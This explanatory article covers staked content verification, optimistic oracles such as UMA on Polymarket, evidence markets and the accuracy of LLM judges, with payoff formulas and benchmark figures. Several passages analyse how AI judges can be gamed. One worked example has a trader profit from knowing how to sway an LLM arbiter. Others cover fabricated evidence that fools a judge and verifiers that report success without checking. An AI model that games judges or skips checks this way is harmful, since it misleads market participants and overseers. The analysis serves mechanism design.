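# Letting AI agents judge content with money at stake and no human review

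## How an agent judges content with money at stake

Software developers increasingly use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to judge text as well as write it. They ask a model to score an essay, compare two answers, or decide whether a reported event took place. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Usually a person reads the verdict and decides what to do. An agent evaluator is an LLM judge that can spend or lock up money based on its own verdict, without anyone reviewing its reasoning first.

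Without money at stake, publishing a false claim costs almost nothing, and generative AI has made it cheap to publish one that reads well. Requiring authors to lock up money that they lose if a claim turns out false makes lying more expensive and can make checking profitable. The locked money is called a stake, or bond. Slashing means taking a party's stake after a ruling against that party. The arbiter, which gives the ruling, can be a model, a panel of models, a vote or a person. Many of these systems run on blockchains, which are shared ledgers where a small program called a smart contract holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules.

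### One claim, from posting to payout

In *Decentralized Curation*, Tunçer describes the rules of a bonded news service called Truth Post. Suppose an author posts a short article reporting that a city council voted on Tuesday to close a bridge, and locks a $400 bond behind it. The article goes live at once, with no check on whether it is true. It can be challenged while the bond is locked, including during a cooling-off period after the author asks for the bond back.

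An agent working for a reader comes across the article. It can buy, by paying for the article or staking money that it is true. It can challenge, by staking money that it is false. Or it can pass and take no position, which requires only reading the article. Truth Post has readers rather than buyers, so this example borrows the purchase from a related kind of system, the market that sells information. This section uses "buy", "challenge" and "pass" for choices that each system names differently.

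If the agent challenges an article, it must name the proposition it objects to and give a ground. Tunçer allows four grounds: the proposition is false, nobody could ever show it to be false, the article is off-topic for the pool (a themed section with its own rules and budget), or the article breaks the pool's template. One successful challenge is enough to reject the whole article, so an article with twenty true sentences and one wrong date is treated as false for payment.

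The challenger stakes a quarter of the author's bond or the pool's minimum, whichever is higher. In this example, the stake is $100. The challenger also pays a tax to the pool and a fee to an outside dispute service, whose jurors decide only whether the challenge should succeed. The table uses three figures invented for the example: a tax of 2% of the bond, a $30 fee, and an even split of a losing challenger's stake between the author and the pool.

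| Net result for | Nobody challenges | Challenge succeeds | Challenge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | $0 | −$400 | +$50 |
| Challenger | none | +$362 | −$138 |
| Pool | $0 | +$8 | +$58 |
| Dispute service | $0 | +$30 | +$30 |

This scheme is a design with little track record. Truth Post launched in 2023 with only the accuracy half of the scheme, and Tunçer considers the launch unsuccessful because so few people used Truth Post.

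Other designs use the same basic structure with different terms. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner et al., 2025) has the author post a "veracity bond", which a challenger must match in full. A human jury rules, and the winner and the jurors share the loser's bond. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), the bond comes from an agent that has carried out a task, and other agents can stake money against its result. In *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade et al., 2026), an LLM accepts or rejects each piece of evidence by default, and anyone who disagrees can stake money to dispute the verdict.

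### The optimistic oracle

The best-known version of this arrangement settles bets. Smart contracts on a blockchain cannot observe outside events, so they get that information from a source called an oracle. An optimistic oracle accepts an answer backed by a bond as true unless somebody disputes it within a set time. UMA runs the optimistic oracle that settles most questions on Polymarket, a prediction market (a site where people bet on events) that handled more than $33 billion in trades in 2025.

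When an event is over, a proposer submits the outcome with a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects posts the same sum, and a first dispute only starts a new round of proposing. A second dispute sends the question to a vote, after a day or two in which people can submit evidence, and the whole process takes four to six days. People who have staked UMA's token vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Holders of 65% of all staked tokens must back an answer for it to win. Voters who miss the vote or land outside the majority lose about 0.1% of their stake, and a disputer who is right collects half the proposer's bond, according to UMA's *FAQs*.

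UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) gives a dispute rate of about 1.3% of proposals. Both figures can be correct, since a first dispute on Polymarket need not lead to a vote. Neither is an accuracy rate, because an undisputed answer is one that nobody staked money against, and perhaps one that nobody checked. Tunçer makes the same point about Truth Post, arguing that a claim that has survived a challenge is better evidence than one that has a bond on it but was never challenged.

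The terms also vary from request to request. In the managed version of the oracle that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited, whoever opens a request picks the bond and the length of the window from a registered range. UMA announced in August 2025 that Polymarket would by default accept proposals only from a whitelist, which had 37 addresses at launch, although Polymarket tells users that anyone can propose. Disputes stayed open to everyone, so a new agent with no record can challenge answers on Polymarket more easily than it can propose them.

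### Buyer, challenger and arbiter

UMA permits bots to propose, dispute and vote, so software can fill every role in the same case. The roles are different, but people often cite evidence about one as if it settled questions about another.

A buyer agent decides whether content is worth its price to the one owner it buys for. If it gets this wrong, most of the loss falls on that owner, who has paid for a bad article or missed a good one, and may act on bad information.

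A challenger has an odder task than it first appears. It gets paid when the arbiter agrees with it, so what it really has to predict is the ruling. An agent can be quite right about the bridge and still lose its owner's stake because the jurors read the council minutes differently. (When challengers wrongly stay away, other people do pay something, because a false claim stays up.)

An arbiter's ruling affects everyone with money in the market, including people who never posted a bond or read the case. On Polymarket, a winning token redeems for $1 and a losing one for nothing, so a wrong ruling pays the wrong side of every open bet.

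UMA's experiment shows how easily the jobs of proposer and arbiter can be confused. The Optimistic Truth Bot (UMA, 2025) is an LLM agent that began shadowing human proposers in March 2025. It posts its recommendations publicly and risks no money. It starts only after a human has proposed an answer, and a checking component marks the bot's answer as unsafe if the market price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. That filter is sensible for a proposer, but it would make an arbiter close to useless when the market is wrong and someone disputes the result, which is when an arbiter is needed. The bot's record as a proposer, however good, therefore can't settle whether it should rule on disputes.

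### What an LLM judge receives and returns

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tests three models as judges of 1,189 questions that Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, had already resolved. Each model received the question, the written criteria for resolving it, and the same packet of up to ten web sources, with titles, publication dates and extracted passages. No source was published later than a day after the market resolved. Because all three models saw the same packet, differences between their verdicts came from how they read the evidence, not how well they searched for it. Each model returned a yes or no with a statement of confidence.

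Kota separates an arbiter's work from forecasting, which means putting a probability on something that has not happened yet. An arbiter establishes whether something did happen, which is closer to fact-checking. A challenger does some of both, since it checks a past event and then forecasts a ruling.

The list of permitted verdicts matters because a judge may not yet have the evidence to decide. The Optimistic Truth Bot can answer "Yes", "No", "50-50" or "Too Early". A judge that can answer only yes or no must guess when the council has not yet published its minutes, and readers can't tell that guess from any other verdict.

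An agent evaluator also needs a rule that turns its verdict and confidence into an action, and the right rule depends on the terms of the system. On the Truth Post figures above, a challenger breaks even if about 28% of its challenges succeed. A Polymarket disputer risks $750 to win $375, so it has to be right about two-thirds of the time to break even. An agent that gives a challenge a 50% chance of succeeding should therefore make it on Truth Post but not on Polymarket, even though its judgement of the content is the same. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that claims it rates 50% likely turn out true about half the time.

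The criteria can fail too. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows a single claim on AITRAP, a platform where LLM agents register claims about the platform's own data and challenge one another with value at stake. The claim was that most "bridges", links that agents make between problem areas, would stay attached to one family of earlier work. As first registered, it did not define a bridge or membership of the family, or specify which data would settle it, so no judge could have ruled on it. Three challenges in three days each forced a rewrite. The final version set a 50% threshold for the first snapshot of the data with at least 20 bridges. In that snapshot, 9 of 79 bridges (11%) were attached to the family, and the claim's author declared it refuted and gave up the stake.

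### Reliability and validity

Before that ruling, Lei and Lei's first script for counting the bridges compared an eight-character fragment of an identifier with full 36-character identifiers. The two never match, so the script reported 0 of 79 and would have done so on every later run. It had reliability, which is giving the same verdict again on the same content, but not validity, which is giving the right one.

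The fault surfaced because the script first had to reproduce nine bridges whose correct labels were already on record. Running the script a hundred times would not have exposed it. Both 0 and 9 fall far below the threshold, so the broken script would have produced the correct ruling and passed any check that scored only the ruling. This is one episode, reported by people attached to the project, but the fault is an ordinary one.

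Testing validity therefore requires cases with answers that the tester treats as correct, called the ground truth. For disputed content, the ground truth is often just an earlier human ruling. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, 2026) reports that models with web access agreed with UMA's final resolution in 89.58% of disputed Polymarket cases and showed strong stability. The stability is a measure of reliability, but the agreement rate measures validity only to the extent that UMA's voters were right. It doesn't show whether the model or the voters were wrong in the remaining tenth of cases. This matters less for a challenger, which earns money by agreeing with the arbiter even when the arbiter is wrong, than for an arbiter, which should not repeat old mistakes.

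### The case for and the case against

One argument for letting agents judge alone is that they are cheap. Kota cites a figure of roughly half a cent per resolution for the Optimistic Truth Bot. UMA built the bot because a human proposer has to be online and reading at the right moment, while a program can run all day. Agents could also help with speed and volume, since Polymarket and similar sites generate thousands of proposals a month, and a disputed one can take most of a week and the time of hundreds of voters. Supporters would also expect a model to apply the same criteria to its thousandth case as to its first. Token voters have a motive to vote truthfully, since their tokens lose value if people stop trusting the oracle, but the system still tends towards what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls "oracle drama". A model holds no tokens and has no bet on the outcome, though its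 operator might. These arguments are plausible, but the claim about consistency in particular needs to be tested.

One objection is that a model's errors are hard to see, because its wrong verdicts are written as fluently as its right ones. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found AI-written news timelines on Polymarket that referred to news stories which do not exist, according to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026). Those timelines were not verdicts, but a model also writes the rationale for its verdict, which could contain similar fabrications. Models may also share their errors. Kota's three models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, so if buyer, challenger and arbiter all run on similar models, a false claim that fools one may well fool them all. Money also attracts manipulation. UMA reports that some people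 encouraged newcomers to propose wrong answers and then disputed those answers for profit, and an agent with a wallet is an obvious next target. Finally, there is no meaningful appeal when a single model has the final word. Barbosa and colleagues let new evidence reopen a jury's verdict, and *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* provides a second challenge period after a ruling, but here the losing party can only ask the same model again, and the more reliable the model is, the more likely it is to repeat its answer.

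## What theory says incentives can and cannot do

An agent evaluator whose only goal is to make money, and which can quantify its uncertainty, can decide whether to buy, challenge or pass with a short calculation. Most of the hard questions about stakes concern one term in that calculation, the probability that the arbiter rules correctly.

### When to buy, challenge or pass

Let p be the agent's probability that the content is true. True content is worth v to the agent's owner, false content causes a loss L, and the owner pays the price c either way. Buying pays when

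pv − (1 − p)L > c

With v = $20, L = $30 and c = $4, the agent should buy when p is above 0.68.

A challenge turns on the ruling, so let P be the probability that the arbiter upholds it. The challenger then wins the author's bond b. Otherwise it loses its own counter-stake s. Taxes and fees, f, don't come back in either case. The expected profit is Pb − (1 − P)s − f, which is positive when

P > (s + f) / (b + s)

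The break-even points in the previous section, 28% on Truth Post and two-thirds on Polymarket, come from this formula. For Polymarket, b is the half of the proposer's bond that a successful disputer collects.

To get from p to P, the agent needs a view of the arbiter. Suppose the arbiter rules correctly with probability a, whether the content is true or false. A challenge can succeed because the content is false and the arbiter sees it, or because the content is true and the arbiter errs:

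P = (1 − p)a + p(1 − a)

With equal stakes of b = s = $100, f = $10 and a = 0.9, the agent challenges only if P exceeds 0.55, which happens when p is below about 0.44. It buys when p is above 0.68 and passes in between. This gap is useful because an agent whose confidence is somewhat off will more often pass than take the wrong side.

If the challenger's stake drops to a quarter of the bond, as in Truth Post, P need only exceed 0.24 (with b = $100, s = $25 and f = $5). The table gives the expected profit from each action, with the arbiter still right 90% of the time.

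| Probability that the content is true | Buy | Challenge with a $100 stake | Challenge with a $25 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −$24.00 | +$38.00 | +$62.50 |
| 0.50 | −$9.00 | −$10.00 | +$32.50 |
| 0.75 | +$3.50 | −$50.00 | +$7.50 |
| 0.95 | +$13.50 | −$82.00 | −$12.50 |

At 0.75, on the $25 terms, the agent makes more by challenging the content than by buying it, even though it thinks the content is probably true. Its reasoning is sound, because under these rules a challenge is a cheap bet that the arbiter will make a mistake.

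The extreme case is a claim that the agent knows to be true. Then P is 1 − a, and on the $25 terms a challenge pays if the arbiter errs more than 24% of the time. Only errors on true claims count, so an arbiter with a good overall record could still be open to this attack if most of its errors are on true claims. Tunçer assumes five jurors who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, so the panel is right about 94% of the time and the attack loses money. If each juror is right slightly less than 65% of the time, the panel's accuracy drops to 76% and attacking true articles breaks even. Tunçer's own payoff formula and simulations cover only challenges to false articles. The replays of settled disputes give evidence on how accurate real arbiters are.

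If the arbiter flips a coin, P is 0.5 whatever the agent believes, so agents should never challenge on the $100 terms and always challenge on the $25 terms. In both cases, a challenger earns no more by knowing whether the content is true.

### How large a bond deters lying

Suppose a false article earns its author V if it survives, and q is the chance that somebody spots it, challenges it and wins. In Tunçer's model, an author who lies loses money on average if the bond exceeds V(1 − q)/q. With the 94% panel, the bond must exceed about 20 times V if challengers find 5% of false articles, twice V if they find 35%, and 0.3 times V if they find 80%.

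That model assumes an author who is caught keeps nothing, but a false article may well have earned its advertising money before the jurors rule. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) analyses AI services that collect payment on delivery, so a cheat keeps the payment even when caught. Deterring cheating then requires that the chance of an audit, times the stake, times the share of the stake that the system slashes, at least equal the gain from cheating. For an author who loses the whole bond, the minimum bond is V/q, which is V more than Tunçer's figure. At a 35% chance of detection, that is about three times V instead of about two.

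Truth Post's simulations of challenges mostly follow from these formulas. With detection at 35%, 67% of false articles survived one round, which matches 1 − 0.35 × 0.94. An attacker who posted 50 false articles on these terms lost a lot of money, but about two-thirds of the articles survived. Such losses would do little to protect readers or to deter someone whose V is an election result. Tunçer says that nobody has calibrated the settings against live data and that detection matters more than anything the jury does. The simulations also hold detection fixed, although a bigger bond should attract more challengers.

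Raising bonds also costs honest participants money every day, because funds locked in a bond can't earn interest elsewhere. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), which models reputation and staking in markets for AI agents, finds that when the forgone return is high enough, a larger stake can make misbehaviour relatively more attractive.

### Evidence Markets

So far we have taken the arbiter's accuracy as given. Hossain and colleagues make an LLM the arbiter and use stakes to correct it. Traders in their evidence market can submit evidence as well as bets, so the market can settle questions that no outside event will settle, such as which of two models is better at a task.

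The betting follows a standard formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each trader moves the market's probabilities and, at the end, receives β times the change they made in the logarithm of the winning outcome's probability. With β = $100, a trader who moves an outcome from 25% to 50% gains about $69 if it wins and loses about $41 if it doesn't. Under this rule, traders do best on average by reporting what they really believe.

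Hossain and colleagues add one rule, which shrinks β as good evidence accumulates. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a smaller β improves the payoff of the trader who caused the drop. Someone who submits evidence that cuts β from $100 to $90 and leaves the probability at 50% earns about $7 whichever outcome wins. The same contribution earns about $2 on average when the market stands at 95%. The rule therefore pays most for evidence when it is most useful.

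Once enough evidence is in, the market draws the winning outcome at random, with better-supported outcomes more likely to be drawn. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it also means the best-supported outcome can lose. Suppose one trader holds a tenth of all the evidence, and the designers want withholding it to change the chance of either of two outcomes by at most five percentage points. Under their bound, the draw must then be random enough that an outcome supported by 80% of the evidence, against 20% for its rival, wins only about 65% of the time. Hossain and colleagues reply that whoever set the question can ignore the draw and read the evidence directly. However, the draw still determines how the bets pay out.

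All of this depends on the LLM keeping out evidence that is irrelevant, wrong or duplicated. It gives reasons with each provisional verdict, and a dispute window opens. Traders who want to object bid stakes in a second-price auction, which normally means that the highest bidder wins but puts up only the runner-up's amount. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same model judges the evidence again, taking into account its first verdict, its reasons and the counter-argument. If it reverses the verdict, the disputer gets the stake back with a small reward from transaction fees. If not, the platform slashes the stake.

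Hossain and colleagues argue that a trader who knows the model erred will profit by disputing, while one without such information "faces zero expected gain" and will stay out. With a $50 stake and a $5 reward, for example, a dispute is profitable on average only if the chance of a reversal is above 91%. An uninformed trader would then expect a loss rather than zero gain and would stay out, but so would an informed trader who is 80% sure of a reversal.

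Traders' bets in the market make the problem worse. Suppose this informed trader has no bets, and a second trader has no evidence but has noticed that the model reverses its decision after a confident objection 40% of the time. A reversal would add $100 to the value of the second trader's bets. The informed trader can stake up to $20 before expecting to lose money, and the second trader can stake up to $70. The second trader therefore wins the auction, puts up $20 and expects to make $30. In this example, a trader can expect to profit from knowing how to sway the judge, whether or not the judge was wrong. The paper calls for upper and lower limits on stakes, partly to stop rich traders from dominating disputes, but a $20 cap here would only produce a tie.

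The second hearing can help because a disputer can bring a fact that the model didn't have the first time. It helps much less when the model had the facts and misread them. The paper concedes that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure" and predicts that better models will reduce its errors.

There are two smaller gaps. A trader who submits fabricated evidence loses nothing if the model rejects it and can try again for free. The paper suggests that a stake on submissions might help. And for questions that an outside event will settle, evidence earns credit for how far it moves the judge's forecast in either direction. If one item pushed the forecast up and another pushed it back down, both would earn credit, and so would a fabricated item that the judge believes.

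### Paying reviewers by comparing their reports

Hossain and colleagues chose a model as gatekeeper after rejecting peer prediction, the older method for getting honest reports when nobody can look up the answer. Peer prediction pays each reviewer according to how their report compares with others'. Paying for simple agreement wouldn't work, because reviewers could all say "true" without reading anything, so the better schemes pay more for agreement that guessing is unlikely to produce.

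The guarantees normally require that reviewers have no other stake in the answer, but in an evidence market they usually have one. A reviewer who already holds a bet wants to approve only the evidence that favours it. A reviewer who plans to bet later wants to reject all evidence, because accepted evidence shrinks β and with it the profit left for later traders. The review payments would have to outweigh these motives, and Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work by Freeman and others showing that this raises both the payments and transaction costs. The objection seems right for markets where reviewers can also trade. It applies less where a platform can hire reviewers with no position, although on a blockchain it's hard to know who has one.

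### Appeals, votes and sealed scores

The protocol in *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), introduced in the first section, has no final judge. An agent posts a bond on work it has done, and if someone challenges the result, the network picks one or more verifiers to rule on it. Anyone who disagrees with the ruling can stake against those verifiers, and a new set then judges them. The process repeats until a result or ruling goes unchallenged.

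Shi and Joo's central condition is that the bond must exceed F/Pₑ, where F is the cost of showing an error and Pₑ is the probability that a result contains one. If showing an error costs $5 and half of all results contain one, a bond just over $10 is enough. This makes challenging worthwhile, provided that every real error leads to a successful challenge, but it doesn't make cheating unprofitable, because the condition leaves out what the agent gains by cheating. An agent that can make $200 from a false result will risk $10. If it has a 50% chance of being caught and keeps the $200 even then, the audit condition above would require a $400 bond. Shi and Joo also use Pₑ for the chance that a wrong result is challenged and, in their conclusion, for the chance of detecting an error. These are three different quantities, and none of them is the arbiter's accuracy.

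Endless appeals have an advantage over a second hearing by the same model, since a fresh verifier may see what the first one missed. But a verifier loses money only when a later verifier disagrees. If they all miss the same error, every level confirms the one below. Shi and Joo recognise this and ask for independent, diverse verifiers and for tasks where errors are practical to demonstrate. Kota's finding that three leading models tended to fail on the same questions suggests that independence is hard to achieve.

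Systems that settle cases by vote have a similar difficulty. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, defines an incorrect vote as one that disagrees with the consensus, so an auditor who is right when the others are wrong faces the same slashing as a careless one. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) shows that a dishonest auditor loses money when the other 19 vote truthfully and their verdict matches the facts. This result is useful for the case of one bad auditor, but it doesn't explain why the other 19 would be right.

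In Tunçer's simulations, slashing rewards collusion once the colluding group is large enough. The simulations cover a second part of Truth Post's design, in which randomly drafted curators score an article's relevance from 0 to 1 and lose money if they land far from the committee's average. Committees had 15 seats, and colluders added 0.30 to their scores. The average error was 0.081 with no colluders and 0.104 with 15% colluders. At 15%, the colluders finished with 14.9% of the stake, no more than they started with. At 20% they finished with 22.6%, and at 30% with 38–39%. So slashing starts to move money from honest curators to colluders somewhere between 15% and 20%. The simulations scored relevance under invented settings, so the numbers may not carry over to votes on accuracy. The mechanism probably does, and agents running on the same biased model could have the same effect without colluding.

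A common safeguard is commit-reveal. Each judge first publishes a hash, a short code computed from the score and a secret number, and later reveals the score and the number. Anyone can then check that the score hasn't changed, and nobody can copy a score while it is hidden. Tunçer points out that this doesn't make judges independent, since they may read the same sources or talk to each other elsewhere. Two copies of one model are even less independent, because they tend to give similar scores without seeing each other's.

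In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) use commit-reveal to stop LLM judges from favouring a known author. Each judge locks in a score before learning which model wrote the answer. In a pilot, seven models scored answers to 58 questions with and without the author's name. The largest reported shift was 7 points, when GLM 5.1 learned that Sarvam M had written answers about the politics of computer chips. But the evidence of bias is thin, because across 18 pairings of judge and author, two showed a statistically significant shift on subjective questions and one on factual questions, and chance alone would produce about one in each set. The protocol could still be worthwhile as a precaution. It proves when a judge fixed its score, but the judge may still recognise an author's style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, and a hash can't show how many times an operator ran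 the model before picking a score to commit.

### The verifier's dilemma

None of these schemes works unless somebody checks the content. Engineers of blockchain systems that publish computations and let others dispute them have long worried about this problem, which they call the verifier's dilemma. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) describe it in three steps in *It Takes Two*. If a system deters cheating, nobody cheats. If nobody cheats and checking takes resources, a verifier does best by reporting success without checking. If no verifier checks, cheating becomes profitable again.

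They also prove a version of it for systems where verifiers can report only success or failure, honest work always passes the check, and checking has some cost. In such a system, no set of rewards and penalties has a stable outcome, meaning one where nobody could gain by changing course alone, in which everyone is always honest. Any stable outcome is a mixture, as in *opML* (2024), a design for running machine-learning models with results posted to a blockchain, where a rational submitter sometimes cheats and a rational validator sometimes checks.

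For news, Tunçer calculates that searching for false articles pays only when examining an article costs less than the share of articles that are false, times the chance that an examination exposes a false one, times the profit from a successful challenge. Under the same $25 terms, with an arbiter that never errs, a known false article is worth $95 to a challenger. If reading an article costs $2 of someone's time and exposes half of the false ones, searching pays only when more than about 4% of articles are false. Below that share, challengers leave, and false articles can build up unnoticed until searching pays again and challengers return. Each challenger also has a reason to wait for others to search, because everyone benefits from a cleaner feed but only the searcher pays for the search.

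Agents change this calculation more than any other in this section. Kota cites a cost of half a cent per case for UMA's bot, which would lower the threshold from 4% of articles to about one in 9,500. If reading were the only cost, cheap models would nearly remove the dilemma.

False alarms also cost the agent money. Suppose 100 articles in 10,000 are false, and an agent catches 50 of them but also flags 2% of the true ones, which is 198 articles. Challenging everything it flags wins $4,750 and loses $5,940. Only 20% of its flags are right, and it needs 24% to break even. A well-calibrated agent would therefore challenge none of the 248, leaving every false article in place. On these terms, false articles have to make up about 1.2% of the total before the agent can profit from challenging what it flags. To lower that threshold, a developer has to make the agent more accurate, because a lower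 price per query doesn't change it.

The older literature offers several remedies, most of which involve giving verifiers something to find.

- *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed rewards for finding errors and penalties for false alarms, but rewards dry up when errors do.
- Truebit, a service for checking computations, has participants post wrong results on purpose from time to time, according to *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022). Arbitrum, a system that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, sends "attention challenges" and penalises verifiers who don't respond.
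- Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, suggests hiding rewards that only a proper search would turn up. Landis also considers random compulsory checks, but finds that they save little when cheating is lucrative. If the gain is 24 times the stake, the system has to check more than 96% of cases.

Landis notes that if errors are planted, someone has to pay the stakes lost on them, and verifiers might learn who plants them and check only the work from those sources. A news service that planted errors would also be publishing falsehoods on purpose.

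Zhao and colleagues combine planted items with peer prediction. If the other verifiers are honest, a verifier who checks honestly expects to recover the cost of checking, and one who doesn't check can't expect a profit. The proof assumes that honest work always looks honest and that verifiers' observations are independent once the truth is fixed. Repeating a computation can come close to meeting these conditions, but judging a news report can't, because a true report may look false and several LLMs may misread it in the same way.

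The dilemma also affects Shi and Joo's formula, because as errors become rare, Pₑ approaches zero and the required bond grows without limit. They sensibly propose funding some challengers to investigate regardless of profit, but then the market no longer pays for its own checking. The funded challengers must also prove that they did the work, since, as *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) observes, a verifier that reports nothing may simply not have checked.

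### Stakes reward knowledge but do not supply it

A large enough bond can attract people who already know that a claim is false and pay for a longer search, but it can't help an agent that examines the content and sees nothing wrong. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two LLM verifiers reviewed 24 reports on computer-network tasks. Each report had one of four kinds of visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24 reports, while a simple program with rules for the four kinds of defect rejected them all.

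The verifiers had no money at stake, and the question of whether models read more carefully when they do belongs with the market experiments. But suppose an agent had read one of those reports, missed the defect and been 95% sure that the report was sound. With an arbiter who is right 90% of the time, it would estimate that a challenge had a 14% chance of success. If the counter-stake is a quarter of the bond, the break-even chance is at least 20% for a bond of any size, so the agent would not challenge even if the bond were $1 million.

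## Tests of how often LLM judges are right

The calculations so far took as given the agent's estimate of the probability that a claim is true and the arbiter's chance of ruling correctly. Researchers test how accurate an agent or arbiter is likely to be by giving a model a fixed set of cases, called a benchmark, and comparing its verdicts with answers they already have. The score depends a lot on where those answers come from.

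### Preferences, expert labels and checkable answers

Tests of LLM judges compare their verdicts with human preferences, expert labels or checkable answers. For preference tests such as MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, people read two answers to the same question and choose the one they like better. The judge scores a point when it picks the same one. Expert labels come from specialists who apply a stated criterion, such as whether a software agent finished its task. Checkable answers can be verified without relying on opinion, for example by comparing an answer with a maths problem's solution or running a code patch's tests. JudgeBench uses checkable answers, and each of its items pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one.

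People disagree about preferences, which limits how well any judge can score on them. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seven people chose between the answers in 23 pairs, and two raters picked the same answer 62.1% of the time on average. The figure is low partly because the study deliberately included 21 pairs on which models had disagreed. Some disagreement is about facts rather than taste. When two LLM judges in the same study preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

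Expert labels and automatic checks can also differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites a benchmark of web-browsing agents on which LLM judges overestimated the agents' success rate relative to expert labels, while rule-based checks underestimated it. In Li's own tests on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Whether that was an error depends on whether the habit matters to whoever pays for the service.

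Tests with checkable answers measure the main skill an agent evaluator needs to challenge factual claims, but news reports rarely come with answers that a program can check.

### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label. It makes a judge look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. If 50 of 1,000 posts are false, a program that calls every post true without reading any of them agrees with the labels 95% of the time.

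Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge's verdicts would match the labels if the verdicts were shuffled at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the program that calls everything true, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0.

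Now take a judge that is right 90% of the time, on true and false posts alike.

| | Judge flags as false | Judge accepts as true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True posts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86, or 0.824, so kappa is 0.076/0.176, or about 0.43. This judge is better than the program that reads nothing, even though its raw agreement is lower.

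Another remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on false ones. On this measure, the program scores 50% and the judge 90%. The choice of measure can change which real model ranks first. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of whether judges can tell if a computer-using agent completed its task, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest raw accuracy, at 89.7%, but another model had higher balanced accuracy.

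### From GPT-4 to the judges of 2026

LLM judges first gained credibility from a 2023 result on MT-Bench. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 approached expert-level agreement there on which answers people preferred.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better: 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They compared each model's verdicts with the labels, repeated cases three to five times to see whether the verdicts stayed the same, and swapped the order of the two answers. In total, the models made about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026.

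MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, barely separates these models any more, so it shows little of the improvement in judges over two years. GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the human raters on 83.2% of the pairs where the raters had a preference, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched them on 85.1%. On JudgeBench, where a coin toss would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%.

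The table gives kappa for six of the 21 models, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
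| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) |

Norman and colleagues report in their abstract that models move by up to 14 places between benchmarks, but in their table of ranks Llama 3.3 70B falls 15, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas of all 21 models are within 0.135 of one another on MT-Bench, so a tiny difference can move a model several places. Llama's fall is meaningful, though, because it trails the leader by 0.05 on MT-Bench and by 0.59 on JudgeBench. A developer who chose Llama as an arbiter because it matched human preferences would have ended up with one of the worst of the 21 models at judging correctness.

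Norman and colleagues' headline finding needs more caution. Every model's kappa on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement, and they attribute the gap to agreement by chance. Chance can't explain most of it. They put chance agreement at about one-third, since MT-Bench has three labels (first answer, second answer, tie), and at that level Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, not the 0.51 they report. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to count. If so, the low kappas partly reflect disagreement over which pairs are ties, and they overstate how often the judges pick the wrong answer.

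Their result on consistency holds up better. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1, the highest of any model, so it almost always repeated its verdict when it saw the same case again. Yet with each answer shown equally often in first and second place, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, where an unbiased judge would be at 50%. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder form of the same problem. A buyer who tested either model by running it several times on the same input would have found nothing wrong. (How much order and wording matter across models is the subject of the next section.)

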